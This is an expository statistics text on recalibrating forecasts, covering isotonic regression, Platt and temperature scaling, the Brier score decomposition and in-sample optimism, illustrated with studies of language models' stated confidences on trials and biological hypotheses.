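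The shape of the correction must be restricted. If no two forecasts are equal, an unrestricted correction can map each forecast to its own outcome. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) points out that the decomposition is then trivial, with MCB equal to the whole loss and DSC equal to UNC. The older remedy is to group the forecasts into bins of fixed width, but the result depends on the number of bins. For one of the Niamey forecasts, Dimitriadis and colleagues got drastically different calibration plots with 9, 10 and 11 bins.

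### Choosing between the line and the steps

Isotonic regression is flexible enough to fit noise as well as a real curve. In the six-case example, it turns a forecast of 70% into certainty on the basis of two events. The apparent gain of 0.076 in the Brier score is probably mostly luck. This problem affects every fit scored on its own data, especially flexible ones. For this reason, *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) uses an isotonic fit only to describe its test results, not as a replacement for the out-of-sample Brier score.

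The two methods' errors shrink at different rates as the amount of data grows. When forecasts can take any value, the mean squared error of the isotonic curve shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/3), according to Dimitriadis and colleagues. Sun and colleagues derive a rate of roughly 1/n for a method that starts from a formula with a fixed number of coefficients, if the formula can match the true curve. If it cannot, part of the error remains however much data there are. Reducing the error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data at the first rate and about 10 times as much at the second. Isotonic regression also reaches the faster rate when a forecaster uses only a few distinct values, such as multiples of 10%.

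The two methods also fall short of the best correction in different ways. Sun and colleagues split the shortfall into miscalibration that remains after the correction and information that the correction destroys. A line with a non-zero slope keeps different forecasts different, so it destroys no information and its whole shortfall is remaining miscalibration. A step function gives many different forecasts the same value, which removes any real differences between those cases.

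Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, measured this loss for seven image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. He fitted each correction on one set of images and scored it on another. These are averages over the seven classifiers, multiplied by 100, with a UNC of 9:

| Correction | Brier score | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.781 | 0.063 | 8.282 |
| Fixed number of bins | 1.832 | 0.009 | 7.177 |
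| Isotonic regression | 0.779 | 0.027 | 8.248 |
| Isotonic regression, smoothed | 0.769 | 0.051 | 8.282 |

Isotonic regression removed more than half of the miscalibration but reduced discrimination by almost as much, so the score barely improved. Joining the middles of the steps with straight lines restored the discrimination. Fixed bins had by far the lowest miscalibration but more than doubled the Brier score, so choosing by calibration error alone would have meant picking the worst method. Resin did not test recalibration with a single straight line.

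Dimitriadis and Puke prefer the line because it is stable and resists overfitting, and because it is the correct shape when forecasts are calibrated. They do not expect reasonably good forecasts to depart far from it, and they found no evidence against it in their data on inflation and financial risk. The line is the safer choice with a few dozen cases, as in most economic records, but with thousands of independent cases isotonic regression can show a bend that the line would miss.

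One simple check for curvature is to plot the isotonic fit and the line together. The two will differ somewhat by chance. Dimitriadis and colleagues use a consistency band to judge departures from perfect calibration. They simulate outcomes many times as if the stated probabilities were correct, redo the isotonic fit each time, and mark the range that the fits cover. Simulating from the line's probabilities instead gives a band for judging the line. Both bands assume that the cases are independent, which forecasts for successive quarters are not.

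The other check is to add (f − f̄)² to the regression and see whether its coefficient differs clearly from zero. In the example with y = f², this coefficient is 1 and the error drops to 0. A squared term detects a single bend, but detecting an S-shaped relation also requires a cubed term.

A flexible curve without the monotone restriction can mislead even on real data. Pohle decomposed the Bank of England's quantile forecasts of inflation and found that discrimination rose at the two longest horizons, where one would expect it to be weakest. Gneiting and Resin traced the rise to fitted curves that sloped downwards. When they used isotonic regression, discrimination generally declined with the horizon.

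### When MCB and DSC can turn negative

Neither MCB nor DSC can be negative on the data used for the fit if the correction is a straight line fitted with the reported loss. Dimitriadis and Puke note that their proof extends to any correction that meets two conditions:

- The correction minimises the same average loss that the decomposition reports.
- The family of allowed corrections contains both the identity, which leaves every forecast unchanged, and all the constants.

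As with lines, the best member of the family cannot do worse than the identity or the best constant. If the best fit is unique, MCB is zero only when the fitted correction leaves every forecast unchanged, and DSC is zero only when the correction is constant. These results do not require the true relation to be linear. Either term can be negative on new cases.

Fitting with one loss and reporting another breaks the first condition. Suppose a forecaster says 0 three times, with outcomes 0, 0 and 3, and says 1 three times, with outcomes 1, 1 and 4. She forecasts the median outcome perfectly in both cases. Least squares fits the line 1 + f, which moves her forecasts to the means, 1 and 2.

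| Fitted by | Reported loss | Loss | MCB | DSC | UNC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Squared error | 3 | 1 | 0.25 | 2.25 |
| Squared error | Absolute error | 1 | −0.33 | −0.17 | 1.17 |
| Absolute error | Absolute error | 1 | 0 | 0.17 | 1.17 |

The middle row still satisfies loss = MCB − DSC + UNC, so checking the sum does not reveal the problem. But its negative DSC suggests that her forecasts are worse than useless, when they are the best possible under absolute error. Mixing two losses can cause trouble even when both target the mean, because they generally lead to different lines in a finite sample. Isotonic regression avoids the problem for these losses, since the same step function minimises all of them.

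Several common recalibration methods fail one of the conditions. Dimitriadis and Puke note that kernel regression, which averages the outcomes of cases with similar forecasts, does not minimise the overall loss. A logistic curve fitted to the raw forecasts generally cannot reproduce the identity. Corrections based on the cumulative beta distribution always increase with the forecast, so they cannot produce a constant. These methods may still correct forecasts well, but a small negative term from one of them may be only an artifact of the method.

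### The grouping term

The gap between the best correction of any shape and the best forecast from all available information is E(C − Q)², which Charpentier and Fernandes Machado call the grouping term. A forecaster reduces everything she knows about a case to one number, and cases with different chances can end up with the same number.

Suppose a doctor forecasts a 30% risk of some complication for many patients. Half of them are young and have a true risk of 10%, and the other half are old and have a true risk of 50%. The complication occurs in 30% of them, so she is calibrated, and her expected Brier score for these patients is 0.3 · 0.7 = 0.21. Of this, 0.04 is the grouping term, the variance of the true risks among patients who received the same forecast. The remaining 0.17 is the expected score of a forecaster who uses age to forecast 10% for the young patients and 50% for the old ones.

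The grouping term is zero only when cases with the same forecast all have the same chance given X. The forecasts don't have to be calibrated. Cleo's grouping term is zero because she said 60% on every wet day and 40% on every dry one. Under the logarithmic score, the grouping term is the information X still provides about the outcome once the forecast is known.

Its size depends on what information we count as available. If a blood test divides the older patients into equal groups with risks of 20% and 80%, including the test in X raises the grouping term from 0.04 to 0.085 and lowers the remaining error from 0.17 to 0.125, without changing the doctor's forecasts or her score.

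Error can also shift from the grouping term to MCB when the recalibration regression includes variables besides the forecast. Dimitriadis and Puke allow such variables, and their non-negativity result still holds. Adding age to the doctor's regression would lower the recalibrated error from 0.21 to 0.17 and raise her MCB from 0 to 0.04, but that 0.04 would reflect information she left out rather than an error of scale.

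## Recalibrating probability forecasts

A straight line fitted to probabilities can return values outside the range 0 to 1. The line 0.27 + 0.8f, which did well in the simulation with √f, turns a forecast of 95% into 103%. Cleo's line, −2 + 5f, would turn a forecast of 70% into 150%. Trimming such values to 1 makes them forecasts of certainty, and two estimated coefficients are a poor basis for that. The usual remedy is to fit the line on an unbounded scale.

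### A straight line in log-odds

The odds of an event are p/(1 − p), so a probability of 0.9 means odds of 9. The logarithm of the odds is 0 at p = 0.5, and it goes to minus infinity as p approaches 0 and to plus infinity as p approaches 1. Platt scaling fits the line on this scale:

log-odds of the new p = a + b · log-odds of the old p.

Every number on the log-odds scale corresponds to a probability strictly between 0 and 1, so the corrected forecast cannot leave the range. In terms of odds, the formula is

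new odds = eᵃ · (old odds)ᵇ,

and dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds gives the new probability. With a = 0 and b = 2, the map squares the odds:

| Old p | Old odds | New odds | New p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 2.33 | 5.44 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 81 | 0.99 |

Below one half the same map works in mirror image, taking 0.4 to 0.31 and 0.1 to 0.01.

A slope below 1 again means the forecasts were too extreme. With a = 0 and b = 0.5, for example, a forecast of 0.9 becomes 0.75. The intercept is easier to interpret than it was for national product, because it describes the cases forecast at 50% rather than those forecast at zero. If a = −1, the event happens in about 27% of the cases forecast at 50%.

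Sometimes only the intercept needs to change. Suppose developers train a model on all the events but only a tenth of the non-events, to balance the two classes. The odds it learns are ten times too high. Setting b = 1 and a = log(0.1) ≈ −2.3 corrects this exactly, turning a forecast of 50% into 9%.

According to the survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021), John Platt proposed the method in 1999 for support vector machines, which output a distance from a boundary instead of a probability. Psychologists were already using the same formula on human forecasts. Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, call it the linear log-odds function and trace the version with a = 0 to Karmarkar in 1978. Machine learning researchers call that version temperature scaling and write b as 1/T.

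Platt designed his method for support vector machines, which produce raw scores, so he put the scores straight into a logistic regression. Doing the same with probabilities is an easy mistake to make, because they need to be converted to log-odds first. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that without this conversion, the method cannot properly calibrate even a perfect model. For instance, a logistic curve that leaves 10%, 50% and 90% unchanged turns 60% into 63% and 99% into 94%.

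### Fitting the two coefficients

Logistic regression of the outcomes on the forecasts' log-odds gives a and b. It minimises the log loss, which is −log p when the event happens and −log(1 − p) when it does not. One can also choose a and b to minimise the Brier score. Han and Budescu minimised a version of this score for forecasts that spread probability over several ranges of inflation.

Log loss penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. If an event happens after a forecast of 0.01% rather than 1%, the squared error rises only from 0.98 to 1.00, but the log loss doubles from 4.6 to 9.2. A few confident misses can therefore pull the slope down much further under log loss. Fitting with log loss also makes the average corrected forecast equal the share of events in the fitting data, which fitting with the Brier score does not guarantee.

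With plenty of data, the choice between log loss and squared error matters only if the true relation departs from the assumed curve, since the true frequency minimizes both losses in expectation. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves, for the classifiers it studies, that Platt scaling fitted by log loss on a large enough holdout set is also optimal for a wide family of losses that includes squared error. In smaller samples, one reason to fit with the loss being reported is that neither MCB nor DSC can then be negative on the fitting data, because the family of Platt maps contains both the identity (a = 0, b = 1) and every constant (b = 0). Fitting by log loss does not guarantee this for the Brier score, though in practice the difference is usually small.

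Dropping the intercept, as temperature scaling does, is riskier because the recalibrated forecast can never cross 50%. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) tested eleven small models on multiple-choice questions and had them state their confidence. One of them, Gemma3-1B, answered 25.5% of a set of school science questions correctly. Its expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, computed in bins, was 0.687. Temperature scaling could only lower its confidence towards one half, which left an error of 0.262. Platt scaling, which has an intercept, reduced the error to 0.030.

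Some implementations force the slope to be positive. *Finite-sample Calibration Guarantees for Binary Segmentation* (2026) does this by writing the slope as an exponential. The constraint prevents weak evidence from reversing a forecaster's direction, but it can also hide when the data favour a reversal. Shen fitted the slope without this constraint, and it was positive for all 22 pairs of model and test.

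### Stated zeros and ones

A forecast of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so it cannot be used to fit a line. The standard fix is clipping, which moves such forecasts slightly above 0 or below 1 before the fit.

In *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, Fezzi (2026) asked four language models for the probability, as a whole number from 0 to 100, that a Phase 3 cancer trial would run to completion. The test set had 675 trials, of which 75.4% were completed. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash answered exactly 0 or 100 for 85% of them. Its Brier score was 0.223, worse than the 0.185 from forecasting the completion rate for every trial. The other 15% of its answers can account for at most 0.15 of that score, so it must have given a wrong answer of 0 or 100 on at least 7% of the trials, which makes its log loss infinite.

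Fezzi clipped the forecasts to the range from 0.005 to 0.995 and fitted the Platt coefficients on one half of the trials to correct the other half, and vice versa. DeepSeek's Brier score fell to 0.148. Its MCB was thus 0.075 and its DSC 0.037, so the answers contained real information that a reader of the raw score would have missed. The other three models had much less to correct:

| Model | Brier, as stated | Brier, recalibrated |
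|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.101 | 0.091 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.129 | 0.123 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 0.130 | 0.125 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 0.223 | 0.148 |

The choice of clipping limit makes no difference if a forecaster says only 0% and 100%, because the fitted slope adjusts to compensate. If she also uses intermediate values, the limit affects how far 0% and 100% lie from them on the log-odds scale. The log-odds of 95% are 2.9. A limit of 0.995 puts a stated 100% at 5.3, and a limit of 0.999 puts it at 6.9, which makes it harder for the fitted line to give 95% and 100% similar recalibrated values. Fezzi's limit suits answers in whole percentages because it lies half a percentage point beyond 1% and 99%. A limit of 0.01 would have merged 0% with 1%, and 99% with 100%.

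Recalibration could not recover gradations that were missing from DeepSeek's answers. Fezzi ran the same prompts six times on 150 of the trials, and for 21% of them the answer switched between 0 and 100. Averaging the runs would give these trials an intermediate probability, which no recalibration of a single run can do.

All of these scores reflect more than foresight. The registry's enrolment figure for a stopped trial is the number of patients enrolled before it stopped, which reveals the outcome, and all four models could name many of the trials from their designs. Without the enrolment figure, recalibration lowered DeepSeek's score from 0.258 to 0.162. On 136 trials that reached a final status from December 2025 onwards, its AUROC was 0.574, with an interval that included 0.5, the value expected from guessing.

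### Why the ranking stays and the bins shift

A single Platt map with a positive slope is strictly increasing, so it preserves the order of the forecasts and doesn't change their AUROC. A negative slope turns an AUROC of 0.61 into 0.39, and a slope of zero makes it 0.5.

In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) collected 1,953 answers by language models to test questions, along with each model's stated confidence that it was right. Platt scaling cut the Brier score of these confidences from 0.326 to 0.232 but left the AUROC at 0.610. A separate model that they trained to read the question and the answer reached a Brier score of 0.164 and an AUROC of 0.863, and no rescaling of the stated confidences came close to that.

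Cross-fitting changes AUROC slightly because the two halves of the data use different maps. A case at 70% in one half may become 74% while a case at 71% in the other becomes 73%, reversing their order. AUROC tends to fall. If events are slightly more common in the first half, the map fitted there gives higher probabilities, and these go to the second half, where events are less common. AUROC falls most for forecasters who repeat a few values, since the two maps separate cases that were tied. This probably explains why DeepSeek's AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.755 while Claude's fell only from 0.923 to 0.921.

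Murphy's reliability and resolution can also change under a single map, because most people compute them in bins of fixed width. Forecasts of 62% and 68% both fall in the bin from 60% to 70%. The map with b = 2 turns them into 73% and 82%, which fall in different bins. If events are more common among the cases originally forecast at 68%, the measured resolution rises, although the forecasts separate the cases no better than before. A map that compresses the forecasts can lower the measured resolution in the same way.

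### Seven models on 6,000 biological hypotheses

The fullest test of Platt scaling on language models comes from Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* Their benchmark, EDB-Bio, asks for the probability that a held-out experiment supports a given hypothesis. The model first reads up to 16 results from other experiments, some closely related and some not. The test set has 2,000 hypotheses from each of three domains:

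- Tahoe: a drug raises or lowers the activity of a gene in a line of cancer cells.
- DepMap: a line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow.
- GWAS: a genetic variant shifts a human trait in a stated direction.

Half the hypotheses in each domain are supported, so a constant forecast of 50% scores 0.25.

Four of the seven models had no training on the task: Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol, and the open model Qwen3 with and without written reasoning. The other three, called Ibis0, are versions of Qwen3 that Igoe and colleagues trained on 32,000 hypotheses per domain. Two of these output a probability as text and were trained with a reward based on the Brier score. The third is a classifier that outputs a number directly and was trained with log loss.

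For each model and domain, Igoe and colleagues split the hypotheses at random into two halves, fitted a and b on each half, and applied them to the other. They did this because coefficients look better than they are when scored on the cases used to fit them. The results below are averaged over the domains, with a UNC of 0.25.

| Model | Brier, as stated | Brier, recalibrated | MCB | DSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
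| Qwen3 | 0.334 | 0.232 | 0.102 | 0.018 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.215 | 0.082 | 0.035 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.288 | 0.206 | 0.082 | 0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.200 | 0.077 | 0.050 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.206 | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.192 | 0.001 | 0.058 |
| Ibis0, classifier | 0.177 | 0.171 | 0.006 | 0.079 |

All four untrained models did worse than the constant on their stated probabilities but better than it after recalibration. Claude Opus 5 trailed the classifier by 0.100 before recalibration and by 0.029 after both were recalibrated, so errors of scale accounted for 71% of the gap. For GPT-5.6-sol, the gap shrank from 0.111 to 0.035, so they accounted for 69%. Recalibration also put both models slightly ahead of the Ibis0 model that reasons in text, which had beaten them by at least 0.07 on the raw scores.

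The classifier improved on the Qwen3 model it was trained from by 0.157 with the probabilities as stated, but by only 0.061 after recalibration. Fitting two coefficients per domain would therefore have produced about three-fifths of the improvement without the training, given a sample of labelled outcomes. Igoe and colleagues stress that a new kind of experiment comes with no such sample, so they treat the recalibrated scores as a bound on what correcting the scale could achieve.

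The untrained models' probabilities were too low overall, which is an error of scale. Igoe and colleagues balanced the source datasets, which were originally imbalanced, so some of this error may have arisen because the models weren't told the new base rate. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but hurt their discrimination.

The straight line seems to have been flexible enough. Igoe and colleagues computed the reliability term in ten bins, and it can detect a curve of any shape. Claude's fell from 0.079 before recalibration to 0.002 after. AUROC fell by at most 0.003 for any model, and binned resolution rose or fell by at most 0.004.

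The classifier's remaining lead over Claude was 0.020 on Tahoe, 0.014 on DepMap and 0.053 on GWAS, so about 60% of it comes from GWAS. In that domain, the classifier gave the correct label an average probability of 0.73 before it had seen any evidence, and 53% of the test measurements had appeared as evidence in the training data. When Igoe and colleagues removed the overlapping cases, the trained models' average Brier scores changed by at most 0.005, so memorisation is not the main explanation. But some of the lead reflects prior knowledge of GWAS results rather than skill at weighing evidence.

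### One map or one per domain

Igoe and colleagues fitted a separate recalibration map for each domain. This mattered for Claude, because recalibration lowered its Brier score by 0.114 on both Tahoe and DepMap but by only 0.005 on GWAS. A single map for all three would have corrected its forecasts too little on the first two and too much on GWAS.

Maps can differ even within one task. *Learning about Markets from Models* (2026) predicts whether people hired through an online platform will stay in their jobs, and fits a separate map for each of three firms. The average gap between predicted and observed retention fell from 8.4 to 5.4 percentage points at one firm, from 8.8 to 5.9 at another and from 6.3 to 3.8 at the third.

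Fitting separate maps leaves fewer cases for each one. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) fits maps to clusters of similar cases and keeps the common map or the raw confidence as a fallback. However, a map can need only a modest number of cases. Hayes and colleagues applied their trained model to answers from four language models that were new to it, and its calibration error was between 0.21 and 0.30. Platt scaling on 100 labelled answers per model reduced the error to between 0.07 and 0.08.

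A recalibration map fitted in one domain sometimes works in another. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) fitted Platt maps on each of three datasets, applied each map to all three, and found improvements for every pair. A map from another dataset occasionally did better than one fitted on the target dataset, when the target had too little miscalibration to estimate a correction from. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) found that a map may transfer well from one dataset to another but badly in the opposite direction. Coefficients chosen without fitting can make forecasts worse. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), a fixed slope of √3 worsened the Brier score by 1.7%.

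Applying different maps to different cases can change their ranking, even when every map has a positive slope. For example, two cases at 70% in different domains may become 55% and 85%. *CaliPPer* (2026), on binding prediction, deliberately does this by letting the coefficients vary with each case's distance measure. The pooled AUROC can then rise, but the gain comes from the information about domain or distance, much as the doctor's forecasts improved with information about the patient's age. Igoe and colleagues avoid this complication by computing every score within a domain before averaging.

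### What carried over to an unseen domain

Igoe and colleagues also trained the classifier on two domains and tested it on the third. They report the improvement on a scale where the untrained Qwen3 is 0% and the classifier trained on all three domains is 100%.

| Unseen domain | Brier score | Improvement kept: Brier | Reliability | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe | 0.254 | 70% | 86% | 10% |
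| DepMap | 0.234 | 46% | 64% | 0% |
| GWAS | 0.299 | 26% | 58% | −7% |

Most of the gain in calibration carried over, but almost none of the gain in discrimination did. The 10% for Tahoe is within sampling error of zero. On GWAS, the classifier separated true hypotheses from false ones slightly worse than the model it started from.

All three domains have a base rate of one half, which Igoe and colleagues acknowledge may explain why the calibration gains transferred. A model that learned only to centre its forecasts on 50% would look much better calibrated in any of them. The percentage improvements are also measured against a very badly calibrated model. On GWAS, the reliability penalty was 0.055 when the classifier had not trained on that domain, compared with 0.011 when it had. The classifier achieved a better Brier score than the constant forecast only on DepMap.

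### Does Platt scaling destroy resolution?

In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) had eight language models rate texts for qualities such as politeness and formality, and state their confidence that each rating was close to the human one. For some models, they also computed confidences from output token probabilities. For all these measures, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from as much as 0.7 to 0.04 or less, but the corrected confidences bunched near the overall success rate. Wang and colleagues call this a "resolution collapse" and say that it destroys the models' power to discriminate, which would undermine much of the above if true. They recommend temperature scaling because it preserves ranks.

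Platt scaling with a positive slope can reduce the spread of forecasts, but it preserves their ranking exactly, as temperature scaling does. For example, setting a = −1 and b = 0.1 squeezes forecasts between 60% and 99% into the range from 28% to 37% without changing their order. Shen found that the Platt maps kept every distinct confidence level for all 22 pairs of model and test, while isotonic regression merged an average of 20.2 levels into 5.3, losing distinctions between forecasts.

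The Brier scores don't support the charge either. Wang and colleagues write that Platt scaling's scores are disproportionately high, but their results show the opposite. Platt scaling had the lower score in all 16 combinations of model and confidence measure, ranging from 0.133 to 0.215, against 0.220 to 0.258 for temperature scaling. For GPT-5-mini, Platt scaling scored 0.157 and temperature scaling 0.249. A constant forecast of 50% would score 0.25, so temperature scaling appears to be the method that collapsed, towards 50%. Shen's result suggests why. If a model is confident and usually wrong, the best temperature scaling can do is flatten its confidence to 50%.

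A narrow range after recalibration reflects how little information the forecasts contain. Calibrated forecasts can spread only as far as their information allows, so confidences that contain little information about success must end up close to the success rate. In *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, Guthrie and Franck (2023) distinguish calibration from spread, which they call boldness and measure as the standard deviation of the forecasts. Boldness can be computed without knowing any outcomes. They stretched forecasts of home wins in ice hockey from a range of 26% to 78% to a range of 10% to 91%, while keeping a 95% posterior probability that the forecasts were calibrated. The order of the games and the AUROC did not change.

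Compression causes trouble for anyone who uses a fixed cut-off. Wang and colleagues used GPT-5-nano to rate statements by the US Federal Reserve and kept only the ratings with a confidence above 90. Strong compression might leave no ratings above that cut-off. Keeping only the confident ratings had already reduced the estimated link between inflation and the Federal Reserve's stance from 0.048 to 0.026, while human ratings gave 0.086. Putting the cut-off through the same map as the confidences would select exactly the same ratings, so the estimate would stay at 0.026.

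## Why recalibration looks better on the data used to fit it

A fitted line follows the noise in its data as well as the pattern. Suppose that, in 20 forecasts by the calibrated forecaster B, the outcomes happened to be unusually high wherever he forecast high values. The regression then gives a slope above 1, which lowers the squared error on those 20 cases but raises it on later cases, where the chance pattern doesn't repeat. According to *A Single-Sample Estimate of Shrinkage in Meteorological Forecasting*, it is widely accepted that a regression nearly always fits new data less well than the data it came from. The size of this effect is easy to calculate for a straight line.

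### The optimism formulas

Hold the n forecast values fixed and let the outcomes be y = α + β·f + e. Here α + β·f is the best line, which one could find only with unlimited data, and the errors e are independent with mean 0 and variance σ². The fitted line differs from the best line by

d = ē + (b̂ − β)·(f − f̄),

where ē is the average of the n errors.

1. The variance of ē is σ²/n, and the variance of b̂ is σ²/Σ(f − f̄)². Each part of d therefore adds σ² to the expected sum of d² over the cases. The total is 2σ², or 2σ²/n per case.
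2. Each error e is the residual from the fitted line plus d, and least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with d. So the average of e² is the average squared residual plus the average of d². The expected in-sample error is what remains after subtracting: **σ²(1 − 2/n)**.
3. Now draw new outcomes at the same forecast values. Their errors are independent of d, so the two variances add, and the expected error is **σ²(1 + 2/n)**.

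Estimating the recalibration line makes the error look 2σ²/n smaller on the data used to fit it and makes the real error 2σ²/n larger, so the gap between the two errors is 4σ²/n. Rosset and Tibshirani (2017), in *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression*, call this gap optimism and give its general form, 2σ²p/n for a regression with p coefficients. The gap is the same size if the true relation is curved, because the curvature raises both errors equally.

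For B, the best line is y = f and σ² is 12, if we treat his earlier figures as exact:

| Cases | Stated forecasts | Recalibrated, in-sample | Recalibrated, new outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 10.8 | 13.2 |
| 100 | 12 | 11.76 | 12.24 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 11.98 | 12.02 |

With 20 cases, recalibration appears to cut a calibrated forecaster's error by 10% on average, but it raises his expected error on new outcomes by 10%. The apparent improvement and the expected harm are also equal within each sample. His in-sample MCB, which measures the apparent improvement, equals the average of d², and the fitted line will raise his expected error on new outcomes by the same amount.

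In some samples, apparent MCB is far above its average. Dimitriadis and Puke show that when the true miscalibration is zero, n·MCB follows a generalised chi-squared distribution in large samples. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with constant variance σ², this is the distribution of σ² times an ordinary chi-squared variable with 2 degrees of freedom. With 20 cases, B's apparent MCB therefore averages 1.2, but in one sample out of twenty it exceeds 3.6, almost a third of his error.

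In practice, the forecast values change as well as the outcomes. Rosset and Tibshirani prove that, for least squares, the expected error at new forecast values is never lower than at the old ones. If B's forecasts are normally distributed, the expected error at new values is σ²(1 + 1/n)(n − 2)/(n − 3), or 13.3 instead of 13.2. For events, the formulas are approximate because the noise variance p(1 − p) changes with the probability p.

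More flexible corrections have more optimism. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) gives Bradley Efron's general result that optimism is 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each outcome and its fitted value. At the extreme, a correction that maps every forecast to its own outcome has an in-sample error of zero and an error of 2σ² on new outcomes. For B, that error on new outcomes would be 24, compared with 16 for always forecasting 5.

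Discrimination also looks too good. A forecaster whose numbers are unrelated to the outcomes still has an expected r² of 1/(n − 1), which is 0.05 with 20 cases and 0.10 with the eleven years that Mincer and Zarnowitz had.

Multiplying the in-sample error by (n + 2)/(n − 2) removes the optimism on average. This is Mallows' Cp, a standard criterion, with σ² estimated from the residuals. For set E's ten forecasts of spending on plant and equipment, the fitted line removed 48% of the squared error and left 52%. Multiplying 52% by 12/8 gives 78%, so a more realistic estimate of the gain is 22%. The adjustment corrects the average but doesn't remove the chance variation between samples, and it can even increase that variation. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (Siegert, 2013) reports that bias-corrected estimates of the parts of the Brier score vary more from sample to sample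 than the ordinary ones.

### When the cases are not independent

The formulas assume that every case brings fresh noise. Suppose instead that the rows come in groups of m, such as m dates on which someone forecast the same question. If the forecasts hardly change within a group, and the errors of any two rows in it have correlation ρ, then 2/n becomes 2D/n in both formulas, where

D = 1 + (m − 1)·ρ.

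If B's 20 forecasts cover five questions on four dates each, and ρ is 0.5, then D is 2.5. Recalibration appears to reduce his error from 12 to 9, but on new questions it raises his error to 15. If the four outcomes of a question always coincide, the apparent error is 7.2 and the error on new questions is 16.8. His 20 forecasts then provide only as much evidence about his recalibration line as five independent cases would.

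Serial dependence has the same effect. In a long series where each error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous one, and the correlation fades geometrically at longer lags, the average error has three times the variance it would have if the errors were independent. This makes the intercept less reliable, and the slope too if the forecasts are themselves persistent, as inflation forecasts usually are. Newey–West standard errors allow for this dependence when testing a = 0 and b = 1, but they don't change the in-sample MCB, which still makes recalibration look better than it is.

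### The break-even rule

Even a miscalibrated forecaster can be better off without a correction if there are too few cases to estimate it. Let M be her true miscalibration, the average squared distance between her forecasts and the best line. Her stated forecasts have an expected error of σ² + M, and after recalibration the expected error on new outcomes is σ²(1 + 2/n). Fitting two coefficients therefore pays off, on average, only if

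M > 2σ²/n.

Forecaster A's M is 32.04, far above the threshold of 0.58 for 20 cases and her σ² of 5.76. Recalibration lowers her expected error from 37.8 to 6.3, and even with five cases it would lower it to about 8.1. Forecaster B's M is zero, so recalibration can never lower B's expected error.

The threshold σ²/n also applies to each coefficient separately. A shift is worth estimating if the squared bias exceeds σ²/n, and a slope is worth estimating if (1 − β)²·Var(f) does. With 20 cases, A's slope would be worth estimating unless it were within 0.07 of 1. For B the distance is 0.39, because his forecasts vary less and his errors are larger. Even if his true slope were 0.7, with the same σ², it would not be worth estimating.

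Tippett, Barnston and colleagues (2005), in *Statistical correction of tropical Pacific sea surface temperature forecasts*, derived the rule for a single slope because they had only 20 years of forecasts. They fitted a separate regression at each point on a map of the ocean. For one detailed model of ocean and atmosphere, this lowered the average error at every lead time up to six months. For a simpler model with smaller systematic errors, it helped only at leads beyond four months for forecasts made in January, and beyond three for those made in July. At shorter leads the correction made the forecasts worse, and a calculation from the in-sample errors predicted a smaller increase in error than actually occurred. They found damping, which shrinks the forecasts, to be the safest kind of correction. It helps in nearly all cases when forecasts vary more than the observations.

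M is unknown in practice, and the in-sample MCB overstates it by 2σ²/n on average. For a correction to be worthwhile, the in-sample MCB therefore has to exceed about 4σ²/n, which corresponds to F > 2 in the Mincer–Zarnowitz test. The usual 5% threshold is much higher, at 3.55 for 20 cases, so a forecaster can pass the test and still be worth correcting. This was probably true of set E's plant and equipment forecasts, which had an F of 3.7. But F > 2 is a noisy guide, because a calibrated forecaster with 20 cases exceeds it about one time in six.

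Clinical researchers face the same choice when they adapt a risk model to new patients. *Update and, internal and temporal-validation of the FRANCE-2 and ACC-TAVI early-mortality prediction* considers four options for two models that predict death after a heart-valve procedure: no change, a new intercept, a new intercept and slope, or new coefficients for every predictor. It uses likelihood ratio tests to select the full revision only if the evidence for it is strong enough. In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, neither this testing method nor refitting every time ever did better than recalibration alone, and both often needed substantially more data to match it.

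### Scoring on cases the line has not seen

A held-out set is the simplest way to estimate what recalibration will do for new forecasts:

1. Before looking at any scores, divide the cases at random into a fitting set and a scoring set.
2. Estimate a and b on the fitting set, along with the mean outcome.
3. On the scoring set, compute the loss of the stated forecasts, of the recalibrated forecasts, and of the constant forecast equal to that mean.

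MCB and DSC are the same differences as before, and a negative MCB means that the correction made the forecasts worse.

The drawback is waste. If B fits on ten cases and scores on the other ten, his expected error is 12 · (1 + 2/10) = 14.4, worse than the 13.2 he would get from a line fitted to all 20, and the estimate rests on ten outcomes. *Evaluation and Optimization of Leave-one-out Cross-validation for the Lasso* (2025) points out that averaging over several held-out sets of the same size doesn't remove the first problem but can greatly reduce the second. Cross-fitting does this, and larger fitting sets deal with most of the first problem too:

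1. Divide the cases at random into k groups, commonly five or ten.
2. For each group, estimate a and b on all the other groups and use them to correct the forecasts in this one.
3. When every case has a corrected forecast, average the loss over all n cases.
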